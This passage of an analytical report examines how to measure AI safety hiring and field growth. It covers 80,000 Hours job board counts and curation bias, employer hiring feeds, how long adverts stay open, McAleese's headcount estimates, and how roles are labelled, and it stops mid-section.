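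Even a small mismatch would change the estimate of the most recent growth. If the dataset's category had only 95 postings a month in the second half of 2024, the later period would have averaged 124, a rise of about 30 percent. If it had 115, the later period would have averaged 114, which is no rise. The series below is the best available, but its last row is much less certain than the two above it.

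| Period | AI postings | Average per month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | unknown | unknown | |
| 2023 | about 756 | 63 | 80,000 Hours' monthly average |
| 2024 | about 1,260 | 105 | 80,000 Hours' monthly average |
| January 2025 to 9 March 2026 | about 1,705 | 119 (perhaps 114 to 124) | Steps 4 and 5 above |

AI postings grew 67 percent between 2023 and 2024, then probably grew much more slowly. The last period includes two Januaries, one of which set a monthly record at the time. If employers tend to advertise more in January, perhaps because new budgets begin, that period's average of 119 is slightly too high to compare with a full calendar year's.

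### How curation creates trends

In July 2023 the number of new physical engineering jobs on the board, such as those in mechanical and biomedical engineering, more than doubled, from fewer than 5 a month to around 10. Staff had labelled these jobs separately from software jobs since October 2022. The higher rate lasted at least until February 2024. The monthly counts alone are not enough to conclude that employers' demand for engineers had risen.

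*An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board* considers the possible causes. The board might have been listing more jobs of every kind, but the update emails showed no such jump. The author might have deleted the older notification emails used as data, but was 85 percent sure this had not happened. Employers might have created many new engineering jobs that summer, but the author thought this highly unlikely because many of the organisations were much older and had probably been advertising similar jobs all along.

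When 80,000 Hours reviewed a draft, it explained that its staff had made a push to find technical biosecurity jobs in June and July 2023, and that many of those jobs were for engineers. Every engineering notification from those two months was for a technical biosecurity role, so the market may not have changed at all.

The numbers in this example are small, but a similar push could have raised the AI count. 80,000 Hours told High Impact Engineers that it expected to list more jobs in technical AI governance, which includes work on controlling access to advanced computer chips. It has also said that it has "gotten better at adding more jobs over the years" and that this may affect the trends in its AI postings. Around the time that AI postings were climbing, it moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career ranking, which would give staff good reason to look harder for openings in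 that field.

Curation can also make the number of listed jobs fall. 80,000 Hours reported in early 2025 that it had seen fewer safety-relevant jobs at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Its staff had become stricter about OpenAI jobs during 2024, which may explain the fall more than OpenAI's hiring does.

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its active effort into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most of what people can do. Some of the resulting changes to the board affected what visitors see first, but not the number of postings. Staff experimented with tags to highlight important roles and with sorting methods that gave more weight to relevance, and they rebuilt the list of organisations around AI.

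Staff also began to spend somewhat less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare, where they would rely more on outside evaluators and accept that they might miss some roles. If they used the saved time to look for AI jobs, the number of AI postings would rise even if employers advertised no more of them. The January 2025 record came at about the same time as the new strategy, so it is difficult to say how much the strategy contributed, if at all.

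Because of automation, dividing the number of postings by the hours that staff spent on the board cannot correct for all this. In the two years to mid-2025, the organisation more than halved the main staff time that the board needed, and it was still listing about 5,000 roles a year. Staff hours were a fair measure of search effort in 2019, when people did almost all the work by hand, but by 2025 an hour of work covered far more adverts.

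The latest change came in July 2026, after the dataset ends. 80,000 Hours cut back on more senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, and slightly widened its criteria for early-career jobs in those areas. It announced no change to its criteria for AI jobs and planned none for biosecurity, nuclear security or research on the most important long-term questions.

The new rules will still raise AI's share of the board. If the board lists 5,000 jobs a year and 1,430 are in AI, AI's share is 29 percent. If the new rules removed 500 of the other jobs, that share would rise to 32 percent with no additional AI jobs. Anyone who continues the series past July 2026 should therefore use the number of AI postings rather than AI's share.

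The July announcement divides roles by whether they are relevant to "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world dramatically, and it includes biosecurity among the fields where such AI creates risks. A future count of "relevant" roles could therefore be much larger than a count of AI safety and security postings, even for the same board and month. By the announcement's measure, about 88 percent of the board's users since the 2025 change in strategy have clicked only or mostly on relevant roles.

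### Telling new jobs from better searching

The most direct way to separate the two is to follow a fixed panel of employers. A researcher would choose, say, 50 organisations that were already hiring for AI safety work in early 2023, and count two things for each year: how many suitable jobs they advertised on their own sites, and how many of those the board listed. The number of postings on the board is then a simple product:

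postings on the board = jobs advertised × share that the board lists

The figures in this example are invented.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable jobs that the panel advertised | 200 | 260 | 1.3 times |
| Share that the board listed | 40% | 60% | 1.5 times |
| Postings from the panel on the board | 80 | 156 | 1.95 times |

The board's count has nearly doubled, but employers are advertising only 30 percent more jobs. The rest of the increase comes from better coverage, which could mean that staff check employers' pages more often or that they accept more of the jobs they see there. To find out which, the board's current staff could review a sample of adverts from 2023 without knowing which ones their predecessors accepted. If they accepted many more, that would show that the board's standard has loosened.

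An organisation that closes or stops hiring should stay in the panel with zero jobs, because dropping it would make the survivors look like the whole field. The panel will also miss growth from new employers, which matters in a field where organisations keep appearing, so the researcher should treat these employers separately. When an employer first appears on the board, the researcher should check whether it was already advertising the same kind of work. If it was, as with many of the biosecurity employers in 2023, the board's coverage has improved. If the organisation is new or has only just started hiring for AI safety, the jobs are new too.

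Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest case of real growth. It did not exist before November 2023, so the board's staff could not have overlooked its jobs before then. Its 215 postings average nearly 8 a month from its founding to March 2026. The board has averaged about 56 more AI postings a month since January 2025 than it did in 2023, so this one employer could explain roughly a seventh of the increase.

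Someone with the 2023 to 2026 dataset could build a first panel without new data from employers, by taking the organisations that appeared in the dataset's first six months and counting each one's postings in every later half-year. This would remove the effect of staff discovering new organisations, but not the effect of staff checking familiar ones more thoroughly. Measuring that second effect would require the employers' own hiring pages.

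## Counting from employers' own hiring pages

A count from employers' own hiring pages doesn't depend on which adverts a job board's staff notice or accept. A program can do most of the counting by reading the employers' hiring feeds.

### How to take the count

1. List the employers. Each one that uses Greenhouse, for example, has a short name that forms part of its feed's web address.
2. Query each feed. Greenhouse's *Job Board API*, the documentation for these feeds, describes a request that returns all of an employer's published posts and needs no password. An optional setting adds the full text of each advert and the department it belongs to.
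3. Remove posts that aren't for a particular job. Greenhouse numbers posts and jobs separately, and an expression of interest has no job number.
4. Classify the rest by written rules, such as which words appear in the title.
5. Save everything with the date, because the employer may take an advert down the next day.
6. Repeat, ideally every day, to see which posts are new and which have gone.

For example, the feed record for Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026) lists a first publication date of 20 August 2026, a location of Washington, and the department "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". A rule based on departments would call it a safeguards job, while a rule based on titles might call it a policy job. The advert gives no minimum years of experience, only a note that the requirement depends on the job's internal level.

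Even an error-free count from a feed is a count of postings, not openings. Greenhouse records the individual openings within each job, but its public feed does not include them. Ashby's documentation page *jobPosting.list* distinguishes listed postings from unlisted ones that should not appear in public.

### The snapshot of 17 June 2026

The best published example of the method is AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), which counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) gives the number of roles at each organisation.

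| Organisation | What it does | Open roles |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of AI models | 24 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and support for the field | 15 |
| Apollo Research | Tests models for deception | 12 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government research and testing | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Research on trends in AI | 5 |
| METR | Tests models for dangerous abilities | 3 |
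| BlueDot Impact | Runs courses | 2 |
| Eleos AI | Studies the welfare of AI systems | 2 |

Goodfire has more than a third of the 69 roles, so a hiring freeze there would have cut the total to 45. Some of the 69 may not be openings, because Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI* mixes open roles with expressions of interest, and the snapshot has no published rule for removing these.

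According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026), the program classifies roles by seniority using words in their titles. A title is senior if it contains a word such as "senior", "staff", "principal", "lead", "head", "director", "chief", "manager" or "founding". It is entry-level if it contains a word such as "intern", "fellow", "junior", "graduate" or "apprentice". Any other title, such as plain "Research Engineer", has no level.

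The program also searches the advert for the minimum years of experience required. An earlier version picked up numbers from visa rules, bans on taking certain jobs after leaving, and phrases like "in the next five years", so the site's author added rules to ignore them. A role counts as open to early-career applicants if its title is entry-level or its stated minimum is two years or less.

By these rules, 32 of the 69 roles (46 percent) had senior titles and 4 (6 percent) were open to early-career applicants. Only 11 of the adverts stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four.

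The senior share may be too high, because an operations manager at a small nonprofit is not necessarily a senior hire. A simple search for "staff" would also catch "Member of Technical Staff", a title some AI companies give engineers at every level. The early-career share is probably too low. At least 33 titles gave no level, and few adverts stated the years of experience required, so a research engineer job that would suit a recent graduate could easily be left out. Fellowships often recruit in rounds, so a count from one day in June may also miss some of them.

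AIS Hiring Snapshot found a nearly identical early-career share at Anthropic and suggests that junior jobs are scarce across the field. They may be, but the Anthropic figure is weak evidence because both shares come from the same rules.

### The employers it could not read

Four organisations on the roster had no feed to query. Redwood Research and GovAI, which researches AI governance, list their jobs in Airtable, and Apart Research and Palisade Research list theirs in Notion. Airtable and Notion are general-purpose tools for storing and sharing information. The site's author planned to add these four employers by hand.

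80,000 Hours listed five roles at Redwood and six at each of the other three in 2026. Adding those 23 would raise the total by a third, to 92. This correction is rough because the dates differ and the two sources give different counts for some employers that both cover. 80,000 Hours listed 11 roles at Apollo Research, close to the 12 in Apollo's feed, but nine at Epoch AI and seven at BlueDot Impact, whose feeds had five and two.

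The snapshot is almost useless for estimating how many jobs are in policy because it leaves out GovAI, the only organisation in the roster's governance category. If 5 of the 69 roles were in policy, the share would be 7 percent. Adding GovAI's six roles, if they were all in policy too, would raise it to 15 percent.

The estimate would be too low even with GovAI, because the roster has only 13 employers, counting Anthropic. It omits other policy organisations on the 80,000 Hours board, such as the Institute for Law & AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. It also omits the research organisation FAR AI, which had 17 open roles on that board, more than any employer in the snapshot except Goodfire.

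Reading employers' feeds removes only part of the selection bias of curated boards, because someone still has to choose the employers. AIS Hiring Snapshot says it removes the bias, but the broader AI Safety Careers board had more than three times as many safety roles three weeks earlier. No later edition of the snapshot is known, so it cannot yet show a trend.

### How long roles stay open

To work out from a snapshot how often employers post jobs, one needs to know how long adverts stay up. The only known figures for this field come from Will Hannay (2026), whose job board covers a few technical specialities. The board checks 94 companies' hiring systems every day and keeps a record of each role after its advert disappears. Among 500 roles that had closed by late August 2026, the median role stayed open for 46 days. A quarter closed within 19 days, and a quarter stayed open for more than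 110.

The medians varied widely by type of work. The median was 19 days for post-training (adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training) and 74 days for human data (collecting and labelling examples for AI systems).

Hannay published these figures in an untitled forum draft that nobody had reviewed, and he hopes to earn money from employers who pay to feature their jobs on his board. But he made the data and method public and asked readers to look for errors. He counts a role as closed when it leaves the employer's feed, which usually means that somebody got the job, but sometimes means that the employer cancelled the search or moved its careers site. He does not say how many of the 500 roles were in each speciality, so some of the medians could be based on only a few roles.

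Using only closed roles also leaves out the slowest to fill. If an employer posts two jobs on 1 June, fills one in 20 days and still has the other open at the end of August, only the first affects the median. Hannay's board had 623 live roles, more than the number of closed roles he measured, and he excluded any that had been open for over two years.

How much this matters depends on whether hiring is growing. If employers post jobs at a steady rate, slow-closing jobs posted months ago keep closing, so a sample of recently closed jobs can include them in proportion. If postings are increasing, a large share of the jobs are recent, and only the recent jobs that close quickly have had time to do so. The true median is then longer than 46 days. A better method would follow every job from its posting date and count those still open as lasting at least as long as they have so far.

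Hannay thinks post-training roles close quickly because companies fill most of them with candidates they already know. How long the adverts stay up isn't enough to confirm this, because a company that gets hundreds of good applications in a week might also take its advert down early.

### Why a snapshot over-counts slow jobs

The formula that connects stock and flow implies that jobs that take longer to fill make up a larger share of the openings listed on any one day. The table applies Hannay's medians to a hypothetical market in which employers post 10 jobs of each type a month.

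| Type of work | Median days open | Live on a typical day | Share of new postings | Share of live postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 19 | 6 | 20% | 8% |
| Alignment and interpretability | 41 | 14 | 20% | 18% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 47 | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| Red-teaming and safeguards | 52 | 17 | 20% | 22% |
| Human data | 74 | 25 | 20% | 32% |

A one-day snapshot would show four times as many human data jobs as post-training jobs, although employers posted the same number of each. These figures are approximate because the formula uses average durations, and Hannay gives only medians.

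Dividing the number of live postings by the time they stay open corrects the distortion. For example, if a snapshot has 12 post-training jobs and 24 human data jobs, employers are posting about 19 post-training jobs a month, which is about twice the 10 or so they are posting for human data.

The same problem could affect the 46 percent senior share in AIS Hiring Snapshot. No known figures show how long AI safety jobs stay open at each level of seniority. If senior jobs stayed open twice as long as the rest, they would make up only 30 percent of new postings.

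### Safety roles on frontier labs' pages

Two saved copies of Anthropic's *Join our team* page, from 7 March and 23 April 2026, allow a small comparison. The table counts job titles, excluding expressions of interest, general policy jobs and jobs protecting the company's own systems.

| Type of role | 7 March | 23 April |
|---|---|---|
| Listed together as the Safeguards team | 14 | 20 |
| Other roles with "Safeguards" in the title | 7 | 5 |
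| Research on alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and societal impacts | 10 | 9 |
| AI safety and AI security fellowships | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 36 |

The Safeguards team's list grew by 43 percent in under seven weeks, but the wider total grew by 9 percent. Most of the added jobs dealt with misuse of Anthropic's products, such as fraud and account abuse, so the growth is weak evidence about hiring for alignment research. The totals are fairly close to the 38 roles on 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page in 2026, but that figure also includes policy and security roles.

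Nine of the 14 Safeguards jobs in the March copy were still in the Anthropic list 47 days later, one of them with a slightly different title. Five had gone and 11 were new. The nine may have been hard to fill, Anthropic may have been hiring several people through each advert, or it may have closed some of the jobs and posted them again. The titles alone are not enough to tell which, but the job ID numbers and publication dates in the feed would help.

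Other published counts of the labs' own pages do not separate AI safety jobs from other jobs. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, undated but probably from around the turn of 2026, used an AI tool to sort jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found the most safety roles at Anthropic and no public vacancies on OpenAI's alignment team, but its safety category includes ordinary security engineering, and it classifies alignment as research.

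*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in early March 2026. It also reported that OpenAI's 21 chip development roles were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 roles in total and about 50 in research. The newsletter had found only seven research postings at OpenAI. Hiring may have changed between the two counts, but they probably also define research differently. Researchers could apply a single definition throughout by using Epoch AI's daily archive of both companies' postings.

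### Rebuilding counts for 2019 to 2022

Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of many careers pages. A researcher could use them to fill the gap in the 80,000 Hours figures for AI jobs. The researcher would first list the organisations that did AI safety work at the time, including those that have since closed. They would then find the saved copy of each organisation's careers page closest to fixed dates, such as 1 March and 1 September, and classify all the jobs by the same rules.

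The biggest problem is the gaps between copies. If an advert is online for less time than the gap, its chance of appearing in a copy is roughly its time online divided by the gap. With copies 180 days apart, a 19-day advert has an 11 percent chance of appearing, and a 74-day advert has a 41 percent chance. Correcting for this would require knowing how long adverts stayed up from 2019 to 2022, but Hannay's durations come from 2026.

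Some archived copies may show no jobs even though the employer was hiring. Greenhouse lets an employer's website load its vacancies through a separate script, and an archive that saved the page without the script's results would show an empty list. The researcher should record such a copy as missing data rather than as zero vacancies. Plain-text copies can lose the headings that show which team each job belongs to. The Safeguards counts above, for instance, depend on Anthropic listing that team's jobs together.

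An old advert may not be for an open job either. Another website still showed a repost of an Alignment Research Center advert, with a note that the centre had filled the position. Candidates could register interest, but the centre would not actively review their submissions.

Forum posts can fill some gaps for small organisations. In a 2022 hiring thread, the Center for AI Safety advertised for a project manager, an operations manager, a research engineer and a chief of staff. Its job feed had 15 roles in June 2026, but a thread and a feed may cover different shares of an employer's jobs. The Alignment Forum's *Hiring* page collects similar announcements from several organisations. These posts usually show when a search began but not when it ended, so they are better for counting new postings than for estimating how many jobs were open on a given day.

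## Headcounts and lists of organisations

Headcounts can cover years from which few job adverts survive, because an organisation's founding date is easier to find than the jobs it advertised in 2019. Stephen McAleese made detailed headcounts of the AI safety field in 2022 and in September 2025. The second, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that the field nearly tripled in three years, from about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE) to 1,100.

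### From a list to a growth rate

McAleese used much the same method both times:

1. List the organisations, with technical and non-technical work in separate tables. In 2025 he searched with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web.
2. Guess the FTE at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. For a company such as Google DeepMind, he looked at its safety research and guessed how many people it would take to produce it.
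3. Add up the guesses.
4. Estimate how many people each organisation had in every year since its founding, add these up by year, and fit a curve to the totals.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 604 |
| Non-technical | 86 | 489 |
| Total | 363 | 1,093 |

He rounded these figures to 300 and 100 for 2022, and to 600 and 500 for 2025. He also gave a range of 140 to 761 for the 2022 total, adding up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation and then the highest. The total could only reach either end if nearly every guess were wrong in the same direction, but the range doesn't allow for organisations he had never heard of. He gave no range for 2025.

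The curve for technical staff grows by 21 percent a year. A straight line fitted the number of non-technical staff well, and McAleese describes their growth as about 30 percent a year. That figure can only be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls over time.

McAleese's 2022 curve grew faster, by 28 percent a year, and predicted 484 technical FTE in 2025. His first 2025 total was 620, so the prediction looked 22 percent too low. A reader then noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese replaced both rows with one row of 30, which reduced the total to 604 and the error to about 20 percent.

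Guesses for individual organisations can vary a lot. In 2022 McAleese first put the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at 30 people. A reader who looked through its staff thought that about six did alignment research. McAleese then counted 40 people on CHAI's website, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and settled on 25. In 2025 he estimated 10, and someone who works there replied that the true figure was about 18. We can't tell from these figures whether CHAI grew or shrank in those three years.

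### How much of the growth comes from a longer list

The 2025 tables include many organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list. Separating them out shows how much they add:

| FTE in 2025 at | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Groups on the 2022 list | 223 | 166 |
| Older groups that McAleese added in 2025 | 143 | 128 |
| Newly listed groups founded since 2023 | 238 | 195 |
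| Total | 604 | 489 |

Only the first and last rows clearly show growth. The combined staff of the 17 technical groups on both lists rose by a third, from 167 to 223. The staff of the 12 non-technical groups on both lists more than doubled, from 76 to 166. The European AI Office and the British and American government institutes account for 85 of the 195 FTE at the new non-technical groups.

The growth rate depends on how many staff the older groups in the middle row had in 2022. If they had none, technical staff grew by about 30 percent a year. If they were already at their present size, the 2022 total should have been about 420 instead of 277, and growth was only 13 percent a year. The 420 is probably a little too high, because the 2022 estimate also included 80 independent researchers, students and others outside the listed organisations. Some of them may have belonged to groups that McAleese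 added later, so they may be counted twice.

The same correction has a larger effect on the figures for non-technical staff. Their number appears to have grown by a factor of 5.7 in three years, but the factor is 2.3 if the older groups were already at full size.

Without the 143 people at older groups, the 2025 technical total would be 461, slightly below the 484 that McAleese predicted in 2022.

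According to the two estimates, the non-technical share of the field rose from 24 to 45 percent. Among groups on both lists it rose less, from 31 to 43 percent, so part of the shift seems real. McAleese may also have counted more broadly in the later estimate. In 2022, after readers objected to his figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, he cut it from 10 to 4. In 2025 his figure for the centre was 25. A staff member responded that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work, which also covers AI ethics and the humanities, was relevant to governing very powerful AI, and McAleese offered to lower the figure. Without that centre, the non-technical share among groups on both lists rose from 30 to 39 percent.

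### Reconstructing the years before 2022

The 2025 estimate is less reliable for the past than for the present. McAleese confirmed to a reader that it uses each organisation's present staff number for every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began, and three people at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2012, although the centre made its first hire in 2015. Another reader, who was already in the field in 2015, remembered at most 30 people doing this research at the time. The estimate for that year is about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high.

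He assumed in his 2022 model that each organisation grew steadily after it was founded. A group that began in 2016 and had 10 people in 2025 would have had one person in 2016, two in 2017 and so on. The table applies both assumptions to the corrected list of technical organisations, including the three that closed in 2024.

| Technical FTE | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present size from the founding year | 134 | 386 | 604 |
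| Steady growth from the founding year | 65 | 185 | 604 |

If each organisation had always been its present size, the technical field would have grown 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, or about 29 percent a year. If the organisations had grown steadily to that size, the field would have grown more than ninefold, or about 45 percent a year. Both estimates use the same list and the same 2025 total, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about past sizes.

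Estimates from the time fit the assumption of steady growth better. A Vox article estimated that about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. Assuming present sizes gives 154 people for that year, while assuming steady growth gives 80. In 2022 McAleese counted 197 people at the organisations he listed by name, which is close to the 185 in the second row. However, the earlier estimates may have used shorter lists of organisations, so they could be too low.

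The assumption of steady growth is wrong for organisations that have shrunk. A review of AI safety organisations for donors, written at the end of 2019, lists spending of $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest. If each member of staff cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, the 2019 budget would have paid for about 30 people. Not all of them would have been researchers, but the 2025 table lists only 10 technical FTE at MIRI, with 2024 as the year of closure. Neither assumption can produce a 2019 estimate larger than a team's final size.

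The same review shows fast growth elsewhere. CHAI's spending rose from $1.45 million to $2 million in 2019. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, took on its second full-time employee that year and increased its spending from $140,000 to $250,000. The institute does not appear in either of McAleese's 2025 tables. Together the three organisations spent 54 percent more in 2019 than in 2018, and they planned to spend about 12 percent more in 2020. Higher salaries or rent can also raise spending, so it is only a rough guide to hiring.

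Saved copies of organisations' team pages would be a better source for 2019. Employees usually stay listed for years, so one copy a year would include most of the staff.

Growth in the most recent years will nearly always look weak on this curve, because new groups are small and hard to find. One reader thought that growth was levelling off, and McAleese answered that 2025 was not over yet. That explains only part of the apparent slowdown, because 2024 was also lower than 2023. Groups founded in 2023 have 136 technical FTE, those founded in 2024 have 83, and those founded in the first nine months of 2025 have 24. The method also can't show a hiring boom at existing organisations. If Anthropic doubled its safety staff tomorrow, the model would double its Anthropic figure for every year back to 2021.

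### People missing from the lists

The CHAI researcher's main objection was that counting by employer misses the many academics who work on AI safety without using the label or belonging to a group that does. McAleese agreed that his total would leave out, for example, a researcher who splits her time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods.

The researcher also pointed out that the technical table omitted many Chinese groups, including some that describe their work as AI safety. McAleese asked for names to add. Another reader thought dozens of other organisations were missing.

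The older groups he added in 2025 have 143 technical staff, equal to about half of his 2022 total, which gives a rough idea of how many people such a list can miss. If the 2025 list is missing a similar proportion, the true number of technical staff is nearer 900 than 600. This is speculative, because some of those groups have grown since 2022 and the second search may have been more thorough.

80,000 Hours made an estimate of its own in December 2022 that shows how much academics can matter. It combined three sources:

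| Source | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field | 196 | 151 |
| An estimate by Gavin Leech, which includes a share of academic research | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 estimate, with small changes | 267 | 81 |

The source that counts academics most broadly gives two to three times as many technical staff as the others. 80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of each column, which gives a single high figure less influence than an ordinary average would. The means were about 312 and 107, and 80,000 Hours estimated a total of about 400 people, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lay between 200 and 1,000. This total is very close to McAleese's for the same year but doesn't independently confirm it, because his figures were one of the three inputs.

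80,000 Hours estimated that another 800 people worked in supporting roles at these organisations, with a range of 2 to 2,357. The range is too wide for the estimate to be of much use, though it suggests that a count of researchers could leave out more people than it includes.

*Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, gives about 400 FTE for 2022, 650 for 2023, 900 for 2024 and 1,100 for 2025. The first and last figures match McAleese's, so the page is less independent of his work than it looks. For early 2024, McAleese suggested about 580, but he got this by applying his old growth rate to the 2022 total, without making a new count. The page describes growth as a consistent 25 percent or more a year, although its own figures imply 63 percent in the first year and 22 percent in the last. Its figures for 2023 and 2024 are best ignored.

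*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, divides the field by research topic instead of by employer. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and the entries include an estimate of FTE. Adding up these estimates may count people more than once, because one person can work on several topics. The names listed under the review's entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for example, include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom works full-time on interpretability. The reviews are more useful for finding groups that a list of organisations has missed.

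### Larger figures for the labs and the British institute

McAleese's tables list 105 FTE at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, 85 of them technical. Anthropic accounts for 40 of the technical FTE and has no entry in the non-technical table. The Cambridge critic pointed out that it makes little sense to count non-technical staff at some frontier labs and not others, and McAleese said he would add more.

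Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, found far more people: 373 working full-time on safety at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist had asked the firm to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles after the labs declined to tell her how many safety staff they employed. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column from March 2026, describes the search as deliberately broad. It included people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws.

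Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all said the figures were too low but would not provide their own. Anthropic said Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The companies have an interest in a high number, but Glass.ai probably did miss some people, because it could only find those with a public trace of their work.

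Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is easier to check because it has published its own staff numbers. AISI's undated job advert, *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, says the institute has grown to around 250 staff. The advert uses the institute's former name, so it is probably not recent. AISI's website reports more than 100 technical staff, alongside policy, operations and strategy teams. McAleese's tables list 75 people at AISI, 50 technical and 25 non-technical.

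Using the Glass.ai figure for the labs and the institute's own staff figure would raise McAleese's 2025 total by about 40 percent, from 1,093 to about 1,540, even though it would change the figures for only five employers. The new total would be less consistent than his, because it would include administrators at the institute but leave them out at many other organisations.

### From headcount to hires

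Farm's rule that hires equal the change in headcount plus leavers turns these totals into an estimate of hiring:

1. McAleese's rounded totals rose by 700 in three years, or about 233 a year.
2. The average of 400 and 1,100 is 750. If 15 percent of staff leave their employer each year, that makes about 112 leavers a year.
3. Organisations therefore made about 345 hires a year, or roughly 350.

The 15 percent turnover rate is an assumption, because nobody has published a figure for AI safety. It has to include people who move between AI safety organisations, since each move creates a vacancy at one and a hire at the other. A rate of 10 percent would give about 310 hires a year, and 25 percent would give about 420.

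McAleese also added older groups, with 271 people in total, to the 2025 list. If those people were already working there in 2022, the field grew by only 429 people, and the same calculation gives about 275 hires a year.

80,000 Hours posted about 1,260 AI roles in 2024, 3.6 times the 350 hires. Turnover can't explain the difference, because 137 percent of these organisations' staff would have to leave each year for them to make 1,260 hires. The average employee would then stay for less than nine months.

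The gap is even larger than it looks, because some hires did not come from a job posting. About 430 of the 1,093 people in the 2025 tables work at newly listed groups founded since 2023, and the founders among them were not hired through one.

### Why there are more postings than hires

Most of the gap probably comes from the two sources covering different employers and different jobs. The dataset of 3,654 board postings includes 540 organisations, while McAleese's two tables list 108 after removing duplicates. Even if all 108 had advertised on the board, more than 400 employers in the postings would be missing from the headcount. Zurek (2026), who analysed the dataset in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, had never heard of most of the organisations. Some may be on the board only for the career capital they offer, which would not qualify them for McAleese's list.

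The two employers with the most published data allow a closer comparison. The postings run from March 2023 to March 2026.

| Employer | Postings on the board | FTE in McAleese's tables | Other headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 253 | 40 | 119, according to Glass.ai |
| AI Security Institute | 215 | 75 | about 250, according to the institute |

McAleese put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 15 in 2022 and 40 in 2025. With the same 15 percent turnover, that growth would require about 37 hires in three years, whereas the board listed 253 Anthropic jobs. The two figures cover different groups of people. The board's staff tagged 45.5 percent of the Anthropic postings, about 115, as information security. People who protect the company's models from theft probably don't count towards McAleese's 40, because he looked for teams working full-time on technical safety research or interpretability.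 He also left out Anthropic's policy staff.

The gap is much smaller using the broader Glass.ai search, which included people who keep AI systems secure and found 119 staff at Anthropic. If Anthropic had built this group from zero since March 2023, and 15 percent had left each year, it would have needed about 145 hires. Anthropic posted more adverts than that, but it says 119 is too low, and some of the adverts may have been repeats.

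There is no such gap at the AI Security Institute. Britain founded the institute during these three years and its staff reached about 250, so at least that many people must have joined. Some may have transferred from elsewhere in government. The board listed 215 of its jobs up to March 2026, fewer than one for each person who joined. Using McAleese's figure of 75 staff would instead give nearly three postings per member of staff.

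## Research, engineering, policy and operations: how roles are labelled

Most AI safety jobs fit into four categories. Researchers produce new findings, for example by testing whether a model deceives its users. Engineers build and maintain software and keep it secure. Policy staff work on rules for AI, either by advising and lobbying governments or by writing a company's own rules. Operations staff handle an organisation's money, hiring, events and management. Many jobs belong to two categories, so the share of jobs in each depends heavily on how those jobs are counted.

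### Titles that fit two families

A research engineer may design experiments or maintain the code that other people's experiments run on. At frontier labs these can be separate jobs. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that safety researchers at the labs test new ideas, while other staff build those ideas into products. The title "research engineer" could describe either job. The second requires senior software engineers, because a product change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions.

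Policy researchers do research, but their subject may be export controls or liability law. A count of people who study AI systems themselves should exclude policy researchers.

Research managers help researchers plan and finish projects, often without running their own experiments. Linnik and Enisa Ismaili, who studied hiring for non-technical roles in AI safety, group them with product managers and event leads. MATS Research instead sorts people by how they contribute. "Iterators" run experiments on an established research agenda, "Connectors" come up with new agendas, and "Amplifiers" support research and manage projects. A research manager would presumably be an Amplifier.

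A chief of staff does whatever the head of an organisation needs, which could be recruitment one month and strategy the next. Linnik and Ismaili class the job as leadership, along with executive director and executive assistant jobs. If the only categories were research, engineering, policy and operations, it would probably go under operations.

Security roles are harder to label than the title "security engineer" suggests, because some people who work on security study new kinds of attack and others write security standards. On the 80,000 Hours board, only about a third of AI postings tagged "information security" are also tagged "software engineering".

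### Why the tags add up to 165 percent

Staff at the 80,000 Hours job board tag each posting with one or more skillsets. The table covers the 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026.

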